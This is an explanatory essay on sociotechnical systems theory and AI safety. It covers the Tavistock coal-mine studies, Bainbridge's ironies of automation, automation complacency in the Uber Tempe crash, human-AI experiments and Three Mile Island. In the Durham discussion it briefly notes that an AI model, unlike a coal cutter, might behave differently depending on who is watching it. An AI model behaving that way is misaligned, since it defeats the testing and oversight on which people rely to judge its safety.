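# Sociotechnical systems theory and safety-critical AI: tight coupling, emergence and the safety of whole systems

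## What a sociotechnical system is

A sociotechnical system consists of the people, technology and organisation that together do some work and affect one another's performance. Coal mines and hospital wards are examples. Sociotechnical systems theory studies these parts as one system. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London developed the idea in British coal mines around 1950. Industrial accident researchers later built on it, and people now use it in arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

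The central question in those arguments is whether anyone can call an AI model safe before knowing who will use it, for what, and under which controls. Some researchers think not, because they see safety as a property of whole systems. Others reply that a model's own behaviour can be the main hazard, whoever uses it. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, so it helps to define the terms with an ordinary example.

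A doctors' practice might use a language model to summarise the letters hospitals send about its patients. The AI model is the trained component that turns an input, here a letter, into an output, the summary. The AI system is the model together with the software, tools, people and institutions through which the practice uses it. It includes the program that fetches the letters, the doctor who reads or skims the summary, and the rule about when to open the original. The doctor works within an organisation, the practice, whose partners decide how many letters a doctor has to clear in a morning and who is told when a summary is wrong. Inspecting the model would not reveal these arrangements, but they help determine whether a bad summary leads to a wrong prescription.

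Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and here the loss is a patient harmed by a wrong dose. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. A patient's record that still lists last month's dose is a hazard even before anyone is harmed, because the patient could get the wrong dose if the pharmacist doesn't notice the error. Reliability is a narrower concept, the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions.

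A system can be unsafe with reliable parts, or safe with an unreliable one. Suppose the specification asks for accurate summaries of under a hundred words. The model could meet it ten thousand times in a row and still make the practice unsafe by leaving out changes of dose, since nobody wrote doses into the specification. Or suppose the model garbles one letter in fifty, but a pharmacist checks every changed prescription against the hospital's letter. The practice may then be quite safe, for as long as the pharmacist keeps checking. Theorists of accidents call safety an emergent property because it depends on how the parts interact, so nobody can judge it by examining one part alone. The model's reliability still matters, because checking a model that invented doses in every other letter would exhaust any pharmacist.

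### The coal mines

Coal was Britain's chief source of power in 1949, but the newly nationalised industry was not doing well. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute, where Ken Bamforth, a former miner, was training in industrial fieldwork. Bamforth visited the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and reported that groups of men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, were exchanging jobs and shifts and managing themselves with very little supervision. Output in the seam was high, absence was low and accidents were infrequent, while the rest of the pit had the same problems as the wider industry.

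The men told the researchers that they had adapted an old practice. Before mechanisation, small groups had dug coal by hand from short faces, and each group had been responsible for the whole job. Mechanised "longwall" mining replaced the short faces with a single very long one, which needed many more men at once. Managers gave each man one task and left supervisors to coordinate them. Trist and Bamforth described the consequences in a 1951 paper on the longwall method. *Sociotechnical Systems*, an account of that paper by the podcast Talking About Organizations, says the technological change tore apart the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit.

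The 1951 paper is about the arrangement that worked badly. The coal industry's divisional board wanted tighter control at the time and feared that news of the Haighmoor seam would raise hopes of self-managing groups. It therefore stopped the research there and, as Trist tells it, objected to the two men even mentioning the seam in print.

Trist concluded from the Haighmoor that machinery does not determine how people must organise around it. Engineers of the period designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and expected better pay or kinder supervisors to make up for the harm to workers. The Haighmoor miners had mechanised but kept their work groups. If much the same equipment could support two forms of organisation, then the form was a choice that could be made well or badly.

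### Joint optimisation

Trist at first wrote of finding the best "match" between the social and technical sides of work. In the 1960s Fred Emery, an Australian colleague, recast this as joint optimisation, which means designing the two sides together instead of fitting one to the other. The technical side follows the laws of natural science, whereas the social side consists of people, who have purposes of their own. Neither side can mine coal without the other. The best design for each therefore depends on the design of the other, and perfecting one alone usually produces a worse system overall.

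This applies beyond coal mining. Whenever a result depends on two things that interact, choosing the best value of one while holding the other fixed can miss the best combination. But it is hard to say what "best" means when one design yields more coal and another yields fewer injuries. Trist listed finding criteria for a good match among the Tavistock programme's remaining tasks, so joint optimisation began as design advice rather than a quantity that anyone could calculate.

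An organisation can prepare for trouble by keeping spare people, each with a single skill, or by teaching each person several jobs. Emery called the first redundancy of parts and the second redundancy of functions. The Tavistock researchers favoured redundancy of functions because it gives a group many more ways to respond when something goes wrong.

### Two coalfaces compared

Durham was the only coalfield that both had the range of methods the researchers wanted and would let them in. There they found a self-managing group of about forty men working an ordinary longwall, which people in mining had thought impossible. *Alternative Work Organizations*, revised from two chapters of a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares this "composite" team with a conventionally organized one.

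Each team worked a panel, made up of two 80-yard faces, one on each side of a main tunnel. The work ran in a cycle over three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, and scufflers cleared out the cut so that others could drill the coal and bring it down with explosives. Fillers shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped the roof as they went. Pullers then moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward, while stonemen lengthened the tunnels. If one shift left a job unfinished, the next had to deal with it. This is a clear example of what later writers call tight coupling, where there is little slack between linked parts.

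The two panels were in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. The conventional panel had 38 men in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own paynote (the slip on which management calculated a group's earnings). The composite panel had 41 men in one team. They split the earnings from a single paynote equally and rotated between tasks and shifts by a system they devised themselves. When they finished one job, they went straight on to the next in the cycle.

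On the conventional panel, each group of workers made extra work for another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind cropping some of the coal and leaving it for the fillers to dig out. Fillers focused on tonnage and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the pullers. Pullers left withdrawn supports in the cutting track, where they got in the cuttermen's way. Each group was doing well by its own measure. The researchers found that 32% of the team's time at the face went on work outside the cycle, and they traced 25 of those 32 percentage points to work that one group had made for another. Nobody complained much, because management paid for the extra work.

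The table gives the main results. A "lost cut" is a cycle the team failed to complete, and "potential" is the researchers' estimate of what each face could have yielded at full efficiency.

| Measure | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | about 0.5% at most |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
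| Shifts lost to absence, no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Shifts lost to absence through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Weeks run before a lost cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of potential | 67% | 95% |
| The same, allowing for poorer haulage | 78% | 95% |

The conventional panel usually needed extra men even to get through its 12 weeks. The composite panel never did.

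The accident figure is the closest of these to a measure of safety, but it counts shifts missed because of accidents rather than the accidents themselves. It would fall if there were fewer injuries, but also if injuries were milder or if injured men could return to work more easily by taking lighter jobs, which the composite team could offer and the conventional groups could not. Trist later wrote that accidents were "cut in half", a somewhat stronger claim than the figure supports.

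The way the men organised themselves plausibly affected their safety through the deputies, the first-line supervisors. A deputy was legally required to patrol the district, test for gas and see that the men supported the roof. On the conventional panel, almost all the rest of a deputy's time went on breakdowns, tub shortages and haggling over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite panel. Trist and colleagues report that the composite panel's deputies could give more time to safety and to anticipating trouble. The colliery manager also had less to deal with, and remarked, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." The night shift went back to doing maintenance, whereas on the conventional panel it had become a rush to clear the day's arrears.

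### Two teams that differed less

A single contrast like this could have many explanations, so the researchers added another. They reasoned that if composite working was the cause, a composite team that kept some conventional habits should do a little worse than one that kept none. They found two composite panels side by side in the same pit, with identical seam conditions, technology, haulage and pay agreement. The men on both were multiskilled, and both teams had chosen their own members.

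The teams had nonetheless drifted into different ways of working. On No. 1 Panel each man tended to stick to one main task in one place, and the two faces had more or less separate teams. On No. 2 Panel the whole team covered both faces, and its two main shift groups alternated every fortnight between filling and the pulling and stonework.

The two panels produced nearly the same amount of coal. No. 2 Panel consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of what was available, or 20 to 30 tons a week. They differed more clearly when conditions worsened. In the last of four periods, each of about five months, the coal grew thinner and the stone in it thicker, the time available at the face shrank, and management ordered a deeper undercut to keep output up. Fillers were now handling 17.5 tons a shift. Single-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel and more accidents there led to a day off,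 while absence on No. 2 Panel hardly changed.

The researchers explain the difference mainly by how each team dealt with a cycle that had fallen behind. The men of No. 1 Panel felt bound to make up the whole delay within their own shift, so that they would not pass it on to their mates. No. 2 Panel spread the recovery over two or three shifts. Its men had worked all the shifts and knew how much each could reasonably absorb. They also moved about more, so a bad stretch of roof did not wear down the same few men day after day, though when things got rough they kept the most critical jobs for the most experienced. No. 2 Panel had no more men and no better machines than No. 1, but it had more slack, meaning spare time, resources or alternatives that help absorb a disturbance.

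### Three panels and two pits

For the first comparison, Trist and colleagues deliberately chose the two most extreme forms of organisation they had found. They claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size, and they expected the better conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. They modelled the comparison on the crucial experiment, which relies on closely matched conditions rather than the number of cases.

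The two faces were in the same seam, but the composite face had 26 inches of coal with 6 inches of stone in it, while the conventional face had 21 inches of coal and an inch and a half of stone. The researchers therefore measured each face against its own potential instead of comparing tons. The conventional panel also had worse haulage. With full allowance for that, its score rises from 67% to 78%, and the gap between the panels shrinks from 28 points to 17. The published potential of 4.5 tons a shift for the conventional face must already include the allowance, since 3.5 tons is 78% of it. The researchers thought the full allowance too generous, because the haulage was poor partly for lack of maintenance, and maintenance suffered because management kept sending the haulage men to help lagging faces. They may well be right, but the seam had also outgrown the haulage originally installed,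 so the 14 paynotes can't account for the whole problem. When Trist retold the story in 1981, he described the comparison face as "similar in every respect" except its work organisation, which is a closer match than the original figures support.

The two groups were also paid differently. The composite men had one shared paynote, with 42% of possible earnings tied to output, while the conventional men had 14 notes that rewarded separate tasks and paid for sorting out the problems between them. The study could therefore be read as a comparison of two pay schemes. A defender of the theory would answer that pay is part of the social system and nobody should expect to separate the two. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the whole package works, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to know which part to copy. The second comparison held pay constant, since both teams shared their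 pay equally. The difference in output was small, but the difference in absence under strain was still marked.

The composite team in the first comparison is No. 2 Panel in the second, so the evidence comes from three teams, not four. If No. 2 Panel simply had exceptional men, both results would be skewed in the same direction. But No. 1 Panel also ran for more than 15 months before losing a cycle, so the steadiness did not depend on one exceptional team. It may have depended on the pit, however. Face workers across the composite panels' pit missed an average of 12% of their shifts, compared with 20% on the conventional panel in the neighbouring pit. Unless most of the composite panels' pit was already working that way, much of the gap in absence probably comes from differences between the pits and not from the form of work.

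The count of made work is the finding least affected by these doubts, because it comes from observing a single panel and doesn't depend on a comparison with a matched coal face. It shows that a quarter of the team's time went to problems that members passed to one another, even though each group was doing the job it was assigned and paid to do. Testing the coal cutter or the cuttermen's skill would not have revealed this.

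The design of the Durham study limits how far its findings apply to AI. Both panels used the same cutting technology, so the study can show that organisation matters when the technology stays the same, but not that it matters more than technology. A coal-cutting machine also doesn't behave differently depending on who is watching it, as an AI model might. The Durham figures are therefore consistent with the view that a model's own behaviour is the main hazard.

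### What became of the idea

The National Coal Board received a report on the Durham work in 1958. According to Trist, the Board did not dispute the results, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset its dealings with the union. Other trials had similar outcomes. In the East Midlands, self-managing groups of 20 to 25 men did well with a new method of continuous mining until the union negotiated special pay for the operators of new equipment. The special pay broke up the groups, and the conventional system returned within a year or two. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, the automatic loom sheds kept group working and its good results, while the non-automatic sheds gradually reverted as training lapsed and new managers arrived who knew little about how group working had begun.

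An American mine tried a self-managing section in the 1970s, and the union took part for the sake of safety. Trist reports that both safety and productivity improved. Then some inexperienced recruits won places on a second such section, which gave them the top rate of pay. The resentment split the union, and the method never spread to the rest of the mine. Trist was recalling these events as a founder of the field, and he had every reason to blame the surroundings rather than the idea. Still, his account fits the theory uncomfortably well, because a good arrangement in one part of the organisation lasted only as long as the pay rules, training and management around it allowed.

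By about 1960 the Tavistock researchers had also begun to study chemical plants and power stations, where workers did a different kind of job. They stood outside the process, watched it, interpreted its signals and adjusted it to keep it steady. This work depended more on perception and judgement than on strength and dexterity.

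## People supervising automated systems

By the early 1980s computers had taken over much of the adjusting in such plants too, and operators spent more time watching the computer. In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, misunderstood what was happening inside their reactor while part of its core melted. Existing theories of safety could not explain how trained people had become so confused about their own plant.

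Erik Hollnagel and David Woods suggested in 1983 that researchers had been studying the wrong unit, and proposed analysing people and machines together as a joint cognitive system that perceives, decides and acts. An analyst using this approach asks, for example, whether the operators and computers in a control room together detect that water is running low and respond sensibly. The operator's skill and the computer's accuracy both matter, but assessing each separately is not enough to answer that question.

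### Two scores, many results

Suppose a machine checks 100 X-rays for fractures and gets 90 right, while a doctor reading the same X-rays alone gets 80 right. The doctor then sees the machine's answers and, wherever the two disagree, picks one. Given only these separate scores, their joint score could be anywhere from 70 to 100.

If the doctor and the machine never misread the same X-ray, they disagree on 30 X-rays, and one of them is right each time. Their joint score would be 100 if the doctor always picked the right answer and 70 if the doctor always picked the wrong one. If the doctor also misreads all ten of the X-rays that the machine gets wrong, they disagree on only ten, and the joint score must lie between 80 and 90.

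So the result depends on whether their mistakes overlap and on how well the doctor can tell which answer to trust. Neither shows up when someone tests the doctor and the machine separately. The doctor's 80 may also fall when the two work together, because the doctor had to study every X-ray to get that score and may not look as hard after seeing the machine's answer.

### The ironies of automation

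*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people supervising automated systems watch less carefully and also become less able to help. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable want to get rid of them, so they automate every task they can and leave the operator with the rest. These leftover tasks were not chosen to suit a person, and are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

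Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. The operator then has trouble telling whether a swinging dial is due to a fault in the plant or to their own last adjustment. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, when controlling the plant takes more than average skill.

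Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time to do this. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

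Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A classic way to make operators pay attention was to require them to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

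Bainbridge thought a more serious problem was that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more into account, the person cannot follow it in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The argument applies less neatly to AI models, because Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow fully specified rules. A doctor can check a model's summary of a hospital letter quite easily by reading the letter, but a doctor who reads every letter has little need for the summaries. The problem is worst where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

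Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

The paper is a chain of arguments based on earlier experiments and has no test of its own, but later accidents fit it well. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, and control passed to two fairly junior pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The plane was high enough to recover if the pilots had lowered the nose, but it hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly by hand.

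Faded skill was probably only part of the problem. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. The control sticks also gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against seeing people as simply the weak part of a system. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove through training, procedures and automation, yet few of those remedies would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge had noticed the same thing about procedures. Instructions cannot cover every possibility, so a plant trains its operators to follow them and then relies on the operators to fill the gaps.

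### When errors become rare

Automation complacency is the drop in performance that comes from monitoring an automated system too little. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research on it for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Arizona. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, so making the system more reliable tends to make human supervision worse.

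The effect on safety depends on whether the model's error rate or the reviewer's attention falls faster. Suppose a reviewer at the doctors' practice described earlier checks the model's summaries, finds a mistake in about one in ten, and so reads carefully. The supplier then updates the model, which now makes a tenth as many errors. The reviewer goes whole mornings without finding a mistake and may start to read less carefully.

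| Per 1,000 letters (invented numbers) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 100 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 95% | 30% |
| Wrong summaries that get through | 5 | 7 |

The number of errors that get through equals the number of letters, times the model's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer misses. The practice has become slightly less safe even though the model is ten times more accurate. The update would help if the reviewer still caught more than half the errors. At exactly half, five would get through, the same as before. Because of complacency, better machines usually help less than you would expect from their own scores, but they don't necessarily make things worse.

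In this example, testing the reviewer on a batch full of mistakes would mislead the practice. It would measure the 95% and expect the new model and the reviewer together to let through one wrong summary in every 2,000 letters, when the true figure was 14. Adding fake errors to everyday work might keep the reviewer alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

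Some experimental evidence supports the pattern outside control rooms. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick on an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. In Mollick's account, recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

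### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, which had been in control for 19 minutes. A driver sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's records and cameras.

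| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then several switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first assumed to be stationary, then to be travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
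| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; holds off emergency braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The sensors worked, and the software predicted where an object would go from its classification and earlier positions. But the software discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers routinely encountered them and trained for them.

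Uber had also limited the car's braking. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, to recheck the hazard or let the driver take over. The software did not alert the driver when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. By then hard braking could not prevent the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

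The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's software switched this off whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-enacted the crash on a test track with a dummy and got similar results. The conflict between the systems could have been fixed before the crash, since Uber later changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on the brakes.

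That left the driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard.

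Investigators called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber's managers caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though they seldom checked the cameras and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. That makes it hard to blame the crash on one unusually careless employee. Still, streaming a show is a deliberate breach of the rules, and a single crash cannot prove that automation caused the distraction.

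Uber had made the driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person who noted how the software behaved. To run more cars, Uber then gave that job to the driver as well, with a tablet to make it simpler. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Every Uber car had a camera facing the driver, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and the driver had earned a performance reward a few months before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager apart from its head of operations, who had no background in safety management.

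When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second wait and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Better software alone might therefore have saved Herzberg, as might an attentive driver or Volvo's automatic braking.

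### Who gets the blame

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision. The agency does not assign legal fault. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, and the company soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF (2019).

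When the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter, Elish used the crash to illustrate what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over what a technology did absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

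Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the software has still met its specification, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. No certificate covers the pilot and autopilot together. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise AI developers who rely on users to watch for dangerous behaviour, because this shifts responsibility for safety on to the users.

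People outside the machine can also end up taking the blame. Google blamed other motorists for nearly all the accidents involving its early self-driving cars, and many of those motorists had run into the back of them. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the motorists expected. Uber's record looks similar. Before the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Rear-end collisions are common in city traffic anyway, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the cars' driving contributed.

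The idea does not fit every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer rather than to the hospital technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern and did not measure how often it occurs.

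The Tempe driver is also an awkward example, because someone who could have prevented the crash by watching the road did not have "limited control" in the ordinary sense. Holding the driver partly responsible seems fair. But Elish's argument does show that punishing the driver would have left the next one alone in the same car, with the same software and the same long stretches of nothing to do.

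### Experiments on people working with AI

Accident reports cover only the cases that went wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

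Results varied widely around this average. Combinations showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding people made it worse when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who know the task well can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are weaker than the AI often overrule it when it is right. AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2023, so the AI may now be the stronger partner in more pairings.

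These experiments may also have given people little chance to get better at working with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. When the AI also explained its answers, the combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone if people got feedback, and to fall short if they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, which no doubt varied in other ways too, so the effect of feedback needs to be tested in an experiment before anyone relies on it.

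A large medical trial had more encouraging results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening ...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

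This is consistent with the meta-analysis because the two studies made different comparisons. The Swedish trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and it had no group in which AI read the scans alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI combinations with the better of the two partners. Radiologists with AI could outperform radiologists without it and still do worse than the software alone.

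The published percentages together imply that radiologists in the AI group found nearly 30% more cancers at screening. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Because the two groups were chosen at random, they should have developed about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would have surfaced at a later screening, and some perhaps never. Finding a cancer early is often valuable, but we cannot tell from the gain in detection alone (80.5% against 73.8%) how many women came to less harm.

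### Divisions of labour that help

In the Swedish trial, the software gave every scan a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores, so a radiologist still looked at every scan instead of waiting for the software to fail. The second radiologist read a small set of scans in which cancer was far more common than usual, whereas the reviewer in the doctors' practice had to search for errors that had become rarer. These features may partly explain why the arrangement worked, although the trial did not test this explanation separately.

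Another approach is to have the person do the work while the machine monitors. Volvo's emergency braking works this way when someone is driving the car. The driver stays busy and in practice, and the software monitors for rare events, a task that would bore a person. Uber's test cars reversed the roles, with the software driving and a person monitoring it. Bainbridge also thought that machines rather than people should monitor for rare events, and added that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late for anyone to intervene.

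How much the machine should take over depends on how busy the person is. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. In another experiment, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

If a failure unfolds within seconds, a person cannot usefully take over, even where the law requires a human supervisor. Bainbridge concluded that the automatic response must then be reliable, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if this is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Uber's software gave its driver an audible warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Google's car project decided that it could not reasonably solve this handover problem and stopped designing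 cars that would need a person to step in.

People who have minutes or hours to respond need practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. Because nobody can simulate unforeseen faults, the training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses. Similarly, doctors at a practice could summarise a few letters themselves each week and compare their summaries with the model's. This would maintain their skill and give them the feedback that most of the experiments left out.

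It is less clear how this applies to AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise several agents at once. One agent's output often becomes another's input, so mistakes can spread and grow before anyone sees them, and the supervisor faces more plausible-looking work than one person can check. The paper does not measure how often this happens. Still, someone who supervises ten agents has to read mostly good work from all of them and gets little practice at doing that work themselves.

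## Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better operators would have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island. He wrote a paper on the accident for the US presidential commission investigating it, then an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), and a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). He argued that in some systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody expects or can stop in time. He called this a normal accident or a system accident.

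Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between parts, so what happens in one quickly forces changes in another.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water that circulated through its core in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where its heat boiled a separate supply, the feedwater, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, kept the loop's pressure steady.

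Around 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The turbine shut down almost at once and the reactor a few seconds later. A reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% of its normal output, so this one still needed cooling. The table lists the four failures that Perrow counted.

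| Failure | Why it would have been minor by itself |
|---|---|
| The feedwater pumps stop | Emergency pumps start automatically |
| Closed valves block the emergency pumps' water | The plant needs this water only if the main pumps stop |
| A relief valve opens to let off pressure, then sticks open | Operators can close a backup valve |
| A light in the control room suggests the relief valve has closed | The relief valve normally does close |

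All four happened within 13 seconds, according to an Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's work. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow notes that three of them had happened before and the fourth involved a new safety device. The relief valve had already failed once at this reactor, and the company then installed the light. But the light only showed whether the control system had signaled the valve to close.

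Water therefore escaped through the valve without the operators knowing. The pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. No gauge showed whether water covered the core. Such a gauge had seemed unnecessary because, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation. The staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer instead, which was rising.

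Emergency pumps had meanwhile begun injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could break the pipes. Within five minutes of the start of the accident, they cut the flow to less than a tenth of that rate. The reactor lost more water, more of what remained turned to steam, and the pressurizer looked even fuller.

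Perrow calls the indications "correct, but misleading". The control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, and the pressurizer was filling up. In normal operation the signal meant that the valve was closed and a full pressurizer meant that the core was covered, but that morning the valve was open and the core was uncovered. Other clues were also hard to interpret. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but it usually was, because the valve had been leaking for weeks. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind.

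Soon after 5 a.m. the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators switched them off to prevent damage. At 6:22 someone closed the backup valve and stopped the leak, which had drained more than a third of the cooling water. Perrow credits the idea to someone who had just arrived, although the staff later gave differing accounts of whose it was. Over half the core melted. The reactor building held, and the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

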